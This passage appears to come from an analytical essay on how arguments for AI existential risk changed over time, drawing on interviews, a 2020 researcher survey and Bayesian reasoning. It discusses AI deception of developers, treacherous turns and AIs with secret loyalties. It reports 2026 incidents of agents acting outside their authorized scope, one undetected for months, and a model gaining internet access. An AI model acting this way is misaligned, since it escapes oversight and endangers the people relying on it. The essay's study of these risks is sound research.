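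Hanson, who had argued with Yudkowsky years earlier about a very fast takeoff concentrated in one place, told AI Impacts that more people had distanced themselves from that scenario over time, but that he hadn't heard as many new reasons for working on the problem early. He thought perhaps a hundred people should pay attention to it while everyone else waited for a concrete design to work on. Shah agreed with almost everything Hanson said, and remarked that it was "kind of" an argument against his own job.

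Gleave did have a new reason. Some organisations are trying very hard to build AGI, and success would transform the world, which he thought justified some effort to make it go well. He added that AI researchers weren't putting much emphasis on building safe and reliable systems, so someone who pushed for this could make a difference. His argument is a version of the "big deal" argument, but it also includes something people can influence, which Garfinkel had found missing.

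These interviews can't show how common such views were, because AI Impacts picked people for their optimism, and doubt about a sudden jump is one of the main reasons for optimism. Five optimists would probably agree that a jump is unlikely whether 30% or 90% of the field thought so. The interviewees also didn't all reach this view independently. Shah credited two posts from February 2018, one of them by Christiano, with making him think continuous progress was more likely.

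The interviews are more useful for showing that people could reject the classic argument and still want to work on AI safety, as Shah, Christiano and Gleave did. They also show where these people thought they might be wrong. Shah and Gleave both told AI Impacts that they didn't understand other researchers' views as well as they would have liked. Shah expected that hearing MIRI's reasons for predicting a fast takeoff would move him towards that view.

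### Shah and Shlegeris

Shah discussed some of these disagreements with Buck Shlegeris, a MIRI researcher, in April 2020. Lucas Perry interviewed them together for a podcast, Future of Life Institute's *An Overview of Technical AI Alignment in 2018 and 2019*. Their estimates were:

| Question | Shah | Shlegeris |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI cause an existential catastrophe? | 5% | 50% |
| Will takeoff be gradual? | 95% if AGI comes within a couple of decades, about 80% if it takes three to five, 65–80% if it takes centuries | 70% |
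| Will there be good alignment techniques that cost little extra by the time they matter? | Perhaps a little under 30% | 30% |

Shlegeris considered a takeoff gradual if the world economy doubles within four years before it first doubles within one. He put the current doubling time at about 20 years, so even the four-year doubling would be extraordinary. At 18, he had imagined a few people solving alignment in a laboratory while everyone else ignored them. In a gradual takeoff, by contrast, the world would be changing wildly before anyone had human-level AI.

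Shlegeris and Shah gave similar answers about takeoff and techniques, but Shlegeris thought a catastrophe was ten times as likely (50% versus 5%). If good, cheap alignment techniques always prevent a catastrophe, and both men give such techniques a 30% chance, then the chance of catastrophe in the other 70% of cases is $0.5/0.7$, or about 71%, for Shlegeris and $0.05/0.7$, or about 7%, for Shah. Shlegeris thought their main disagreement might be about how well people will coordinate and how strong the incentives for alignment will be.

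Shlegeris also said that gradual versus fast takeoff didn't matter enormously to his estimate, because he expected a high chance of doom in either case without good techniques. He thought a jump unlikely and was still very worried, which shows that people who stop expecting a jump may not become optimistic. The AI Impacts interviews could give the opposite impression because AI Impacts had deliberately looked for optimists.

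The numbers are very rough. Shah had partly anchored his 5% on what he told AI Impacts, and he said on the podcast that it assumed a gradual takeoff. When Perry asked if the risk would rise to 10% in a fast takeoff, Shah said yes. In the earlier interview he had put the chance of doom after a discontinuous takeoff at 70%, though he was far less certain of this than of his other figures. Unlike the 70%, the 10% assumes more work by long-termists, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole difference.

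Shah and Shlegeris also disagreed about how good the early arguments had been. Both had once believed that a rational AI must seek power because it maximises expected utility, and both now thought this was a mistake. Shlegeris still thought the early arguments were pretty good overall. Shah thought the early researchers probably had good reasons for worrying but hadn't written them down well, and Shlegeris agreed that the written arguments seemed flawed. If that's right, some of the shift in published arguments came from people writing down what they already believed, much as Dai had told Ngo.

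### Will people fix what goes wrong?

Shah was optimistic mainly because he expected AI systems to fail in small ways before they could fail in ways that kill everyone, and expected people to learn from the small failures. He thought some researchers would agree that small failures would come first but not that people would learn from them. Bergal had the impression that MIRI researchers expected developers to work around each problem and redeploy the system. She suggested looking for cases where people in technology had fixed a software problem even though the fix hurt their short-term profits.

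Shah gave fairness as an example. Someone noticed that AI systems were treating people unfairly, and a great deal of research followed. Companies kept using the systems in the meantime, which Shah thought was right because the benefits outweighed the harm. The example supports his claim that researchers respond to problems. It is less reassuring about an AI that deceives its developers, because leaving such a system in use while people look for a solution could let it succeed.

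Bergal asked what would happen if people didn't recognise a failure for what it was. Shah thought an AI would almost certainly have to deceive people to cause their extinction, since otherwise they would turn it off. He said he would be very surprised if nobody had caught a less harmful deception first, but admitted he had no particular argument ruling this out.

Gleave was less sure that researchers would act in time. Aeronautical engineers have very high safety standards, but their early designs still crash. AI researchers didn't have the same focus on reliability, and Gleave didn't expect them to develop it without strong commercial or outside pressure. Self-driving cars had a reasonably good safety record, but he noted that their risks are very obvious.

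Competition might also stop companies from taking time to fix problems. Shah thought racing was against even a selfish company's interests, because it would gain a little power but make extinction a little more likely. For example, a company might value its survival at 100 and the extra power at 1. If racing adds 2 percentage points to the risk of extinction, the expected loss of 2 outweighs the gain of 1. But if racing also adds 10 points to the company's chance of a decisive strategic advantage, which it values at 50, it gains another 5, and racing is in its interest. Shah said he would worry more if racing could bring an advantage like that, or if people still disagreed about whether the risk was real once AI was powerful.

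In the podcast, Shah said that being able to test techniques on weaker systems adds a lot of safety. Shlegeris doubted that such tests would cover the most important problems. He imagined an AI as capable as a dog, one as capable as a human, and one as capable as a thousand copies of the mathematician John von Neumann. He argued that some ways of controlling dogs don't work on people, and that if a problem appears only in superhuman systems, the most important test of a technique for solving it can't be run on a weaker system. Shah replied that the worrying motives could appear even before dog-level AI, and that he didn't know what further problems Shlegeris expected after that.

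Events in 2026 partly tested Shah's expectation. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describe the companies' responses to incidents in which AI agents had acted outside their authorized scope. Both companies paused some training and strengthened their monitoring, and OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold. So failures short of catastrophe came first, and the companies accepted delays to deal with them. But a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, noted that by Anthropic's own account its earliest incident had gone undetected for roughly three months. Anthropic said that its audits before release hadn't warned it of misalignment this severe, and it called the work of preventing such behaviour "unsettled science". According to The Straits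 Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI paused training again after a research model gained limited internet access in September, and resumed on 1 October. The companies' response supports Shah's view that developers would react to warnings, but it is not yet clear whether they have fixed the underlying problem or only the failures they noticed.

### Seventy-five answers

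Clarke, Carlier and Schuett ran their survey in August 2020 and published the main results in 2021. They wrote to 135 prominent researchers, who were either independent or at leading organisations for AI safety and governance, and 75 (56%) replied. They didn't choose people for their optimism, so their sample is much better evidence about the field than the interviews are, though the people who didn't reply may have had different views.

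The survey asked respondents to suppose that an existential catastrophe due to AI had happened, and to say how likely it was that each of these scenarios was the cause:

- **Superintelligence:** a single AI with hostile goals quickly becomes capable of complete world domination.
- **Influence-seeking:** developers accidentally train several AIs to seek influence, and these fail catastrophically once they are capable enough.
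- **Easy-to-measure goals:** AIs pursue what is easy to measure instead of what people care about, and people permanently lose some influence over the future.
- **War:** developments in AI lead to or worsen a war between humans, which causes the catastrophe.
- **Misuse:** someone causes the catastrophe by deliberately misusing AI outside such a war.

The influence-seeking and easy-to-measure scenarios come from Christiano's *What failure looks like*. Respondents could also choose "other scenarios".

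The median answer was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five named scenarios and 20% for "other scenarios". The means were between 15% and 18% for the named scenarios and 25% for "other scenarios". These numbers don't measure how likely respondents thought a catastrophe was, because the question had them assume that one had already happened. A respondent who put the total risk at 0.1% could have given the same answers as one who put it at 90%.

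The scenarios had similar medians, but individual researchers did not think them all about equally likely. Most respondents (64%) gave at least three scenarios no more than 10% each, and every scenario got 70% or more from at least one respondent. For the superintelligence scenario, the middle half of the answers ran from 5% to 20%.

Respondents' answers differed from the mean answer by an average of 9 to 18 percentage points, depending on the scenario. The average would have been 0 if everyone had agreed, and about 28 if the respondents had split evenly into six camps, each certain of a different option. So the variety came partly from individuals who took several scenarios seriously and partly from researchers who disagreed with each other. Confidence was generally low, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 ("completely uncertain") to 6.

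The survey is good evidence that by August 2020 researchers were concerned about AI for several kinds of reasons. On average, respondents assigned about a quarter of the probability to war and misuse together. They assigned about half to the three scenarios in which misaligned AIs gain power, but only about a third of that half to a sudden takeover by one system. Misaligned AI was still the largest single concern, but most respondents no longer saw sudden takeover, the scenario people remember from Bostrom's book, as the main way it would lead to catastrophe.

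The choice of respondents and the wording of the questions affect these shares. The survey included governance researchers, who may be more likely than technical researchers to think about war and misuse. Its definition of a catastrophe due to AI was broad enough to cover a nuclear war in 2050 that a well-aligned AI would have prevented if someone had built it in time. The survey's designers confirmed that they had meant to include such cases, but said respondents might not have realised this. They also acknowledged that the scenarios partly overlapped, and thought it had probably been a mistake to name one of them after *Superintelligence*, which describes many scenarios.

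When asked to compare their view with the one they held in their first year in the field, 69% of respondents said they had lowered their estimate for the superintelligence scenario. These recollections are only indirect evidence that opinion had changed, but they are the closest substitute for an earlier survey, because nobody had put the same questions to a comparable group in, say, 2014. They bear on Garfinkel's dispute with his readers, because an influx of newcomers wouldn't explain why other people report having changed their minds.

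However, the respondents may not have become less worried about a sudden takeover. Suppose someone once gave it an 8% chance and all other AI catastrophes 2%. If a catastrophe happened, there would be an 80% chance that it was a sudden takeover. If this person then read Christiano's scenarios and raised the 2% to 8%, the 80% would fall to 50%, although they would think a sudden takeover as likely as before. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett warned about this themselves. The answers also depend on people remembering what they used to think, and the survey couldn't reach anyone who had stopped believing in a jump and left the field.

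## Whether a change of reasons counts against the conclusion

Most of the researchers who answered Clarke, Carlier and Schuett's survey had come to think a sudden takeover was a less likely route to catastrophe, but they still worked on AI risk. An outsider could reasonably wonder whether their reasons had much to do with their conclusion. You might wonder the same about a friend who calls a restaurant bad because of the fish, learns that it doesn't serve fish, and then calls it bad because of the noise.

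Garfinkel warned about this pattern, justification drift, in his London talk, calling it a potential "check engine light" for motivated reasoning. Such drift is a reason to check for motivated reasoning, but it doesn't prove that there was any.

Garfinkel had particular reasons to expect motivated reasoning about AI. It is more fun to talk about than most causes, it's a surprising answer to the question of what matters most, and by 2018 an interest in it had become part of effective altruist culture. He worried more because outsiders couldn't be relied on to correct the community's mistakes. Few sceptical experts wrote down their objections, and other sceptics might keep quiet for fear of sounding ignorant. People who try to influence the far future also can't see how well they are doing, so they can't use results to correct their mistakes.

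In *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety*, Ngo counted the number of arguments as weak evidence against their quality. He wrote that more arguments usually make a claim more likely, but that weak arguments are easy to make up and one strong argument can outweigh them all. He thought the problem was worse because nobody had made clear which assumptions the arguments shared.

### Newcomers, changed minds and emphasis

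Ngo had suggested that newcomers might have disagreed with the founders, that the founders might have changed their minds, or that only the emphasis had changed. He didn't think any of these reflected badly on anyone, since getting everything right the first time is "an absurdly high standard". But he told Dai that the first two would be weak evidence against the importance of AI safety.

This makes sense, because in both cases people who knew the original argument well stopped finding it convincing. The newcomers are perhaps more worrying, since someone who changes career because of an argument and then stops believing it has a personal stake in finding another argument for the new career.

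If only the emphasis changed, nobody has rejected any of the arguments. Dai's best evidence that only the emphasis changed was early writing. He cited extrapolated volition, the early fear of competition among many AIs, and Yudkowsky's "SysOp Scenario", which would in effect replace physics with a different set of rules, partly to remove vulnerabilities that real physics leaves open. This concern is close to what Ngo listed as misuse and vulnerabilities.

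Dai's history fits this account too. In 2020 he told Garfinkel that the classic arguments hadn't fully captured his reasons for pessimism, and he linked to his old posts to show it. He has also pointed to a 2004 message in which he argued that MIRI, which then had another name, shouldn't try to build a safe AI.

Old documents are better evidence of what people used to think than memories are, but they show only that an idea existed at the time. A person can write about an idea without relying on it. We can't tell from Yudkowsky's distrust of present human values, for example, whether he would have considered AI an emergency without an intelligence explosion.

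The commenter who wrote about 5 and 500 cognitive modules gave a version of the emphasis explanation in which successes in narrow AI meant the argument no longer needed an explosion. Dropping a premise because it is unnecessary, rather than because it looks false, makes an argument stronger if the remaining premises are equally plausible. But this explanation doesn't fit Christiano and Grace, who had argued that a sudden jump was unlikely, not that it was unnecessary. The commenter also allowed that Ngo's other two explanations were true to a small extent.

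A commenter on *Thoughts on Ben Garfinkel's "How sure are we about this AI stuff?"* thought the field had stressed one line of argument a bit too much, the "local FOOM" (an intelligence explosion inside a single system) of an AI that maximises a utility function. Some outsiders then dismissed the whole field because they thought it had no other argument. If so, part of the later change was a correction to how the field had presented itself. But many respondents also reported lowering their estimates for the superintelligence scenario, so unless they misremembered, that correction wasn't the whole change.

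### How much change is too much?

Dai and Ngo then argued about how much change should be worrying. Dai said that even an important field would have some newcomers who disagree and some founders who change their minds. He thought this counted against the field only if it was more common than one would expect in an important field, and he didn't think it was.

Ngo replied that the expected amount "is not a special point". He had found more shifts than he had thought there were, and he said this should make him slightly less confident. For example, his opinion of the original arguments might fall from "absolutely incredible" to "very very good", and he didn't see how having expected such arguments to be merely very good could cancel that loss of confidence.

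Bayes' rule, the standard formula for changing a probability in response to evidence, settles most of this. Let $S$ mean that the risk is serious and $D$ mean that the reasons for worrying about it drift. Then

$$P(S \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid S)\,P(S)}{P(D \mid S)\,P(S) + P(D \mid \text{not } S)\,P(\text{not } S)}$$

*Illustration, with invented numbers.* Suppose someone starts out 50% sure that the risk is serious. They think drift is 60% likely if it is and 80% likely if it isn't. After they learn that the reasons have drifted, their probability is

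$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.5}{0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.8 \times 0.5} = \frac{0.30}{0.70} \approx 43\%$$

In this example, drift would probably occur even if the risk were serious, but it still counts against a serious risk because it is even more likely if the risk isn't serious. Dai's test is therefore wrong as he first stated it. The test should compare how likely the observed change is under each hypothesis. If drift were 80% likely either way, the probability that the risk is serious would stay at 50%. If drift were more likely for a serious risk, perhaps because serious risks attract better critics, it would count in favour of the risk being serious.

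Dai was right that the amount of change can matter, though. The same illustration can divide the cases into little, moderate and large change, and count the last two as drift:

| Amount of change | Likelihood if serious | Likelihood if not serious | Probability that the risk is serious afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 40% | 20% | 67% |
| Moderate | 45% | 45% | 50% |
| Large | 15% | 35% | 30% |

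Someone who hears only that the reasons have changed lowers their confidence in the conclusion from 50% to 43%. If they then learn that the change was moderate, they should return to 50%. A moderate change is neutral because it is equally likely whether the conclusion is true or false, not because anyone expected it.

Ngo's reply also needs a qualification, because finding more change than he expected should lower his confidence only if larger changes are relatively more likely when the risk isn't serious. That is plausible, and true in the table, but his surprise alone doesn't establish it. Dai had misread Ngo as saying that the mere existence of the first two kinds of change should lower confidence. By the end of the exchange, he agreed that people who discover more of these changes than they had assumed should become less confident.

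Nobody has measured the real likelihoods, but we can check the illustration by considering what it would have meant if the reasons had not changed. In the illustration, no drift would raise the probability from 50% to 67%. But a community that watched deep learning take over AI and still gave exactly the same argument in 2020 as in 2014 would look inattentive, and few sceptics would find the argument more convincing. So for this field the two likelihoods should probably be fairly close, and the drift should change people's confidence in the conclusion only a little.

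Readers can also count the same evidence twice. Someone who reads Bostrom, decides that the case for a jump is weak and becomes less worried has already accounted for that weakness. Learning that Christiano rejected the jump for the same reason should lower their worry only slightly further. The shift in arguments is most informative for people who can't evaluate the arguments themselves and have to rely on how experts behave.

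The experts' behaviour also differed from what Garfinkel had feared. People inside the field published the objections, and his own estimate of the probability of an existential accident fell roughly tenfold. The community stayed interested in AI, which met Garfinkel's definition of a warning sign, but not everyone kept the same conclusion. The reasons may also have changed less than the stocktakes suggest, since Joe Carlsmith later held that the core of the case had stayed the same.

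### Fears about nuclear weapons

Ngo credited Beth Barnes, who had commented on his draft, with an argument against his own warning. Before anyone had built a nuclear weapon, people could have feared that such weapons would be used deliberately, go off by accident, destabilise politics, or set off a far larger chain reaction than anyone expected. Ngo thought that the members of an anti-nuclear movement in the 1930s or early 1940s might have had reasons as varied as those of AI safety advocates, and that their overall concern would have been entirely valid.

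Suppose most members of the movement had joined because they feared that a nuclear bomb would set off a chain reaction and ignite the atmosphere, and physicists had then shown that it wouldn't. Members who began citing accidents and deliberate use instead would have looked like a clear case of justification drift, but they would have been right to stay worried.

But Barnes and Ngo chose the example knowing that nuclear weapons turned out to be dangerous. The example shows that a serious risk can produce many different worries, which makes $P(D \mid S)$ reasonably high, but it gives no information about $P(D \mid \neg S)$. To estimate that, someone would have to look at technologies that turned out to be harmless and see how often people who feared them kept finding new reasons.

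Dai cited the example of nuclear weapons against Ngo in another exchange, early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Ngo had said that almost all arguments are bad, especially arguments about the future, which have to invent new concepts. He wanted to see a lot of work on an argument's assumptions, and on how it might fail, before giving it even a moderate probability. Most of the arguments Dai had collected in a post on disjunctive AI risk had not been criticized in even one blog post.

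Ngo suspected that a few well-developed arguments made the others look better than they were. He asked Dai whether each argument would still be compelling if Yudkowsky were wrong about intelligence explosions and Christiano were wrong about influence-seeking AIs. This is a good test of whether the new arguments can replace the old one or only seem credible because of it. Ngo withdrew the question after Dai answered that he had written many of them for exactly that situation, in which there is no explosion and somebody builds an AI that tries to do what its user wants.

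Dai and Ngo still disagreed about who had the burden of proof. Dai compared Ngo to someone before the nuclear age who thinks the only well-developed argument against nuclear weapons is that they might ignite the atmosphere, and who concludes that the world will be safe if people build only bombs that can't do so. Dai expected risk to grow with power, as he thought it had through two world wars and the nuclear age, so he didn't think he needed a detailed mechanism to expect danger from AI. Ngo placed the burden of proof on anyone who proposes a way the world might end.

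Ngo then read three of Dai's posts and thought they relied on concepts too abstract to trust. He wrote that someone a thousand years ago might have said the most important thing was progress on "metatheology", and that people now should be able to explain why their own concepts are better. His standard seems right for deciding how much weight to give a particular new argument. It is less helpful for estimating the total risk, since an argument can be undeveloped just because few people have worked on it.

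### An exchange on LessWrong in January 2020

Researchers kept their conclusion, but this is weaker evidence for it than it looks. In *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?*, a blog post that LessWrong readers discussed in January 2020, Philip Trammell described how a group can end up unanimous about something false. People who hear an unusual claim and aren't convinced drop out at various points. If 1,000 people start and half leave after each of three rounds of argument, 125 remain who know the arguments well and believe them. They can say that nearly everyone who has engaged with the arguments agrees, whether or not the claim is true.

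One commenter doubted that the process would continue indefinitely, because if the claim is false and there are enough arguments, even the people who stayed will eventually encounter the weak ones and the counterarguments. Another pointed out that prominent people tended to stress one line of argument, such as the intelligence explosion, so someone who left after hearing only that argument had not rejected the others.

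Trammell's point matters for justification drift because people who stop believing the conclusion tend to leave the field, while those who stop believing a reason for it but still accept the conclusion tend to stay. A field can therefore keep its conclusion through several changes of reasons without anyone deceiving themselves.

A participant in the discussion who had studied the arguments and remained sceptical thought that researchers had become more optimistic since *Superintelligence*, partly because more of them accepted gradual progress and partly because "there's been a shift in arguments". Someone else asked which of the book's core arguments researchers had given up. Those about power-seeking, for instance, or about what happens when an AI optimises an imperfect measure very hard, didn't obviously fail for deep learning.

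The sceptic answered by pointing to the idea of a single project leaping ahead of the rest of the world. This fits Adamczewski's analysis, in which several steps of Bostrom's argument depend on a jump. The defender didn't remember Bostrom's book relying on a jump, and asked how a jump affected the basic question of whether humanity should think about AI safety at all.

They were partly answering different questions. Someone can give up the idea of a sudden jump in AI capabilities and still have good reason to study AI safety, as Shah did. But giving it up does affect how much people need to solve in advance. The sceptic expected gradual progress to bring smaller disasters first. Bostrom had compared humanity to children playing with a bomb, and the sceptic suggested that if progress were gradual, the children would instead get increasingly powerful firecrackers.

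The sceptic also asked why researchers would have changed their arguments if the old ones were sound. The sceptic would have expected sound arguments to be refined, but many of the new ones seemed entirely new. The defender answered that writing about inner misalignment, which Bostrom hadn't discussed, is no evidence against anything he did discuss. The sceptic replied that inner misalignment was a refinement, because it divides the old alignment problem into two levels, and that Christiano's scenario in which the world goes out with a whimper was a better example of something new.

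Two people looking at the same literature disagreed about what counted as a change of reasons. The defender insisted that inner misalignment was a separate problem, even though that would make the field's reasons seem to have changed more.

Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, thought much of the shift came from new people writing rather than from people changing their minds. The sceptic accepted this but said the new people would have used the old arguments if they had found them convincing. That doesn't follow, because researchers get little credit for repeating a published argument. Another participant, who had gone to Bostrom's institute to study the treacherous turn, said that well-funded organisations now wanted tangible progress, so people chose problems on which they could publish results. An argument can disappear from new papers because nobody knows how to work on it, even if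 everyone still believes it.

The sceptic wasn't especially optimistic and regretted using the word, because the main disagreement was about whether the traditional sources of risk were compelling. The sceptic expected future civilisation's values to be quite different from ours by default, mostly through gradual drift and competition. Another participant begged people to stop saying "optimistic" when they meant optimistic about one part of the problem.

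The sceptic drew a different lesson from the shift, which was that work done long before powerful AI exists may miss what matters. Researchers had once thought it safe to assume that an advanced AI would maximise a utility function and prioritise improving itself, but within a few years many people on LessWrong had rejected even these minimal assumptions or come to doubt that they were useful. Other participants replied that the field might have needed the old ideas to reach the new ones, and that being unable to prepare for a risk makes it greater. The sceptic conceded the second point but thought the absolute risk could still be low. A change of reasons can therefore be better evidence against a research programme than against the existence of the danger it addresses.

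Changing reasons also make the case hard to criticise. In *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk*, Sempere (2023) admitted that he was largely reacting to a worldview from the circles around MIRI and LessWrong in 2016–2019, "which nobody might hold now". He still considered the risk from AI important, but objected to people treating catastrophe as almost certain. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complained that they had "no standard argument to respond to". The complaint is reasonable, though it would also apply to a real danger that could arise in several ways. Critics can at least ask each person how much of their worry depended on the jump, and whether they worried less once they stopped expecting one.

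## How complete the inventories were

Five of the stocktakes cover enough ground to serve as inventories of the arguments for AI risk: Garfinkel's talk, Ngo's list, Dai and Kokotajlo's list, Adamczewski's essay and Shah's review. These people had different aims, so one way to judge how complete their inventories were is to see whether they found the same arguments.

### Five inventories compared

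In the table, "yes" means that the inventory lists this family of arguments, or a large part of it, as a separate item. "Partly" means that it comes up in passing or as part of another item, and "no" means that it isn't among the arguments set out. Garfinkel's column covers only his 2018 talk. Dai and Kokotajlo's column covers their list as it stood at the end of 2020.

| Family of arguments | Garfinkel | Ngo | Dai and Kokotajlo | Adamczewski | Shah |
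|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover after a jump | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Gradual loss of control | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Inner misalignment | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Misuse and totalitarianism | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Great-power war | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | No |
| Value erosion | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Lock-in and philosophical error | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Yes |
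| Human unreliability | No | Yes | Yes | No | Partly |

All five stocktakes mention takeover after a jump, gradual loss of control and misuse, though sometimes only briefly. Dai mentions the intelligence explosion in brackets. Garfinkel didn't include gradual loss of control among his three cases for working on AI, and brought it up only when an audience member suggested that AI differs from a steam engine because it is a machine for solving problems. His talk covers misuse mainly as terrorism. Shah's *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review* gives misuse little more than a clause, about technologies that people aren't ready for.

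Value erosion is the only family with its own place in just one inventory, Adamczewski's. What got onto a list depended partly on whom its author had been talking to, and two other families depend on fewer people than the table suggests. Great-power war has its own place in Garfinkel's talk and in Adamczewski's essay, but Garfinkel supplied many of the ideas for that essay. Human unreliability has its own place in Ngo's list and in Dai's, but Ngo took it mainly from Dai. Ngo also thanked Nate Soares, who ran MIRI, for explaining the target loading problem and arguing that it mattered.

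An inventory's completeness also depended on its subject. Shah's review leaves out great-power war because he was reviewing alignment research. A few months later, he brought up war near the beginning of *What's been happening in AI alignment?*, a talk based on the review. He called the relationship between the United States and China a big concern and said that AI would provide better and better ways of fighting, which might eventually lead to extinction. In his draft summary of Adamczewski's essay, he had written that he knew less about risks unrelated to alignment, that his own work didn't really address them and that he had no idea how likely they were.

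Biologists have a method for estimating how many fish live in a lake, and it gives a rough idea of how much the inventories might have missed. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back and see how many fish in a second catch already have marks. If the catches contain $n_1$ and $n_2$ fish, and $m$ fish are in both, the estimated total is

$$N \approx \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

Counting only the "yes" entries, Ngo and Adamczewski each have five families and share three, which gives an estimated total of $25/3$, or about 8, in line with the table's eight rows. But Garfinkel has three families and shares only one with the five in Dai and Kokotajlo's joint inventory, which gives an estimate of 15 and would mean the table is missing seven.

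With numbers this small, one more or one fewer overlap changes the estimate a lot. The method also assumes that the two inventories are independent, but Ngo and Shah both helped Adamczewski with his essay, Shah gave Ngo comments on his list, and Ngo cited Garfinkel. People who read each other's drafts will agree more often than by chance, which makes the estimate too low. The total also depends on how broadly someone defines a family. Ngo called his categories rather subjective, with a significant amount of overlap.

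### What readers said was missing

Dai complained that Ngo's list left out the argument from philosophical difficulty, which is that a good future requires answers to hard philosophical questions. Dai had been making this argument since the field's early days and joked that he had apparently not been very successful. He thought this requirement made the target people have to hit with AI even smaller than it otherwise looks.

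The omission is a little odd, because Ngo did include the human safety problem. Dai had written about human safety partly in response to a proposed solution to the philosophical difficulty, in which AIs protect users who care about philosophy until those users have worked it out. Dai objected that it would be hard to keep the users safe for that long. Ngo had therefore listed Dai's objection to a solution without listing the original problem. This can easily happen when someone builds an inventory from current conversations, since people who have discussed a problem for years tend to talk about the latest disagreement.

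Another reader thought Ngo should have connected his list to earlier writing, such as Arbital, a website with many explanatory articles on alignment, and Sotala's paper on disjunctive scenarios. Ngo replied that he couldn't think of an obvious omission, except perhaps sections of *Superintelligence*, but that he was biased because he had already included what he thought most important. Sotala varied the number of AIs and the size of their advantage separately, while Ngo's maximiser argument combines a particular kind of agent with very rapid improvement, so someone who started from Sotala's categories might have noticed combinations that Ngo's six arguments don't cover.

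Dai's list gives the best measure of how much one well-informed person can miss, because he asked readers for omissions and dated the additions. He began with 26 items, and the list had 35 by August 2021, so he had thought of about three quarters of them in the first couple of hours. William Saunders suggested two of the missing items. One was that people might learn to align one AI with one person but not many AIs with many people. For example, AIs that negotiate for their users might agree to give more control over the future to whichever users turn out to have more accurate beliefs, even about irrelevant matters, which the users might not want. Saunders's other suggestion was that a religious or ideological group could control the AIs and impose its values on everyone else.

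The later additions include quite different dangers. An item from October 2020 describes persuasion tools, or some other narrow AI, damaging people's collective ability to work out what is true and leading them into a disaster they might have avoided. The items from August 2021 describe narrow AI that lets many people build weapons of mass destruction, and a world where many powerful actors have the means and the incentive to devastate civilisation. That last item is the closest on the list to great-power war.

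None of the five inventories separately lists harms that people could survive one at a time but not together. Garfinkel came closest. He named unemployment, inequality, terrorism, shifts in the balance of power and misjudged weapons as things that might each make the world less stable, but he was collecting possible causes of war or collapse and didn't ask how they would affect one another. Dai considered making a graph with arrows between the items on his list, which would have been a natural place to show combined harms, but the published version is still a plain list.

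A more basic limit is that these people could list only arguments they had heard. Garfinkel told his audience in 2018 that many arguments existed only in private conversations or in people's heads, and that he couldn't say how compelling those were. When someone asked how to help, he recommended asking people who worried about AI which reasons they found convincing, and writing up the answers. He had started doing this himself and had found that the reasons were quite diverse and that many were ideas people wanted to write blog posts about but hadn't.

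All five inventories are also in English, and their main readers were a small community that used the same few websites and went to the same conferences. If Chinese officials or American trade unionists had their own reasons to expect a catastrophe from AI, these authors would probably not have heard them. If all five include an argument, that is good evidence that this community was discussing it, but an argument's absence from all five is much weaker evidence that nobody believed it.

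### Disempowerment and coups

Later work is a harder test of the inventories, because nobody compiling a list in 2019 could have copied from it. Two publications from 2025 are especially useful because each details a danger that doesn't require an AI to suddenly pull ahead and take over the world.

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could permanently lose influence over their civilisation through many small steps. Economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well partly because they needed people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. If AI can fill these roles, institutions have less reason to serve people, and people's other means of control, such as voting and spending, may also stop working.

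*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) is about the risk that a small group uses AI to seize power. It was written for Forethought, a research organisation that studies how to prepare for advanced AI. It describes leaders who replace people with AIs loyal only to them, insiders who build secret loyalties into AIs that others use, and a few people with exclusive access to the most capable AI.

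| Claim in 2025 | Nearest match in the inventories | How close |
|---|---|---|
| People can lose control without a jump or a planned takeover | Ngo's prosaic alignment problem; Dai's gradual loss of influence; Adamczewski on Christiano and Grace | Very close |
| AIs that replace workers reduce people's influence over the economy | Ngo on AIs that run the main corporations and earn most of the money | Close |
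| States that don't need their citizens have less reason to serve them | Garfinkel on unemployment that damages domestic institutions | Weak |
| Culture made by AIs may stop serving human interests | Dai on accidental corruption of values; the 2020 item on persuasion tools | Partial |
| Aligning each AI with its operator isn't enough | Ngo and Saunders on many AIs and many people; Adamczewski on value erosion | Close |
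| Leaders can replace the people who might refuse to support a coup | Ngo on automated surveillance and enforcement | Close |
| Insiders can give AIs secret loyalties | Ngo on hackers who tamper with training data | Weak |
| A few people can have the strongest AI to themselves | A 2019 addition to Dai's list, on power concentrated among AI's human overseers | Close |

The inventories listed most of these conclusions but fewer of the reasons for them. Ngo explained how leaders might use automated surveillance to keep power. Davidson and colleagues explain more about how leaders might gain it, because AI can remove the need for other people's cooperation. Suppose a coup fails if any one of 20 officials refuses to go along, and each official is 90% likely to obey. The chance that all 20 obey is $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%. If obedient AIs replace 15 of them, the chance rises to $0.9^5$, or about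 59%, even though each remaining official is still 90% likely to obey.

The clearest gap in the inventories is secret loyalties. Ngo expected hackers to make AIs commit errors, but an AI with a secret loyalty can do its job perfectly until the person it secretly serves wants something else. It behaves much like the AI in Bostrom's treacherous turn, except that a human gave it the hidden goal on purpose. The inventories mostly treat hidden goals as a problem with AIs and the abuse of power as a problem with people, which makes it easy to overlook a danger that combines them.

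*Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* also touched on culture, but only in a bracketed aside. Ngo speculated there that having many AIs could make even a single AI harder to align. An AI might try to respect its user by working out what the user would want if it didn't manipulate them. But if another AI would then manipulate them instead, the answer no longer reflects the user's own values. This is one of the ways in which well-meaning AIs could distort what people want.

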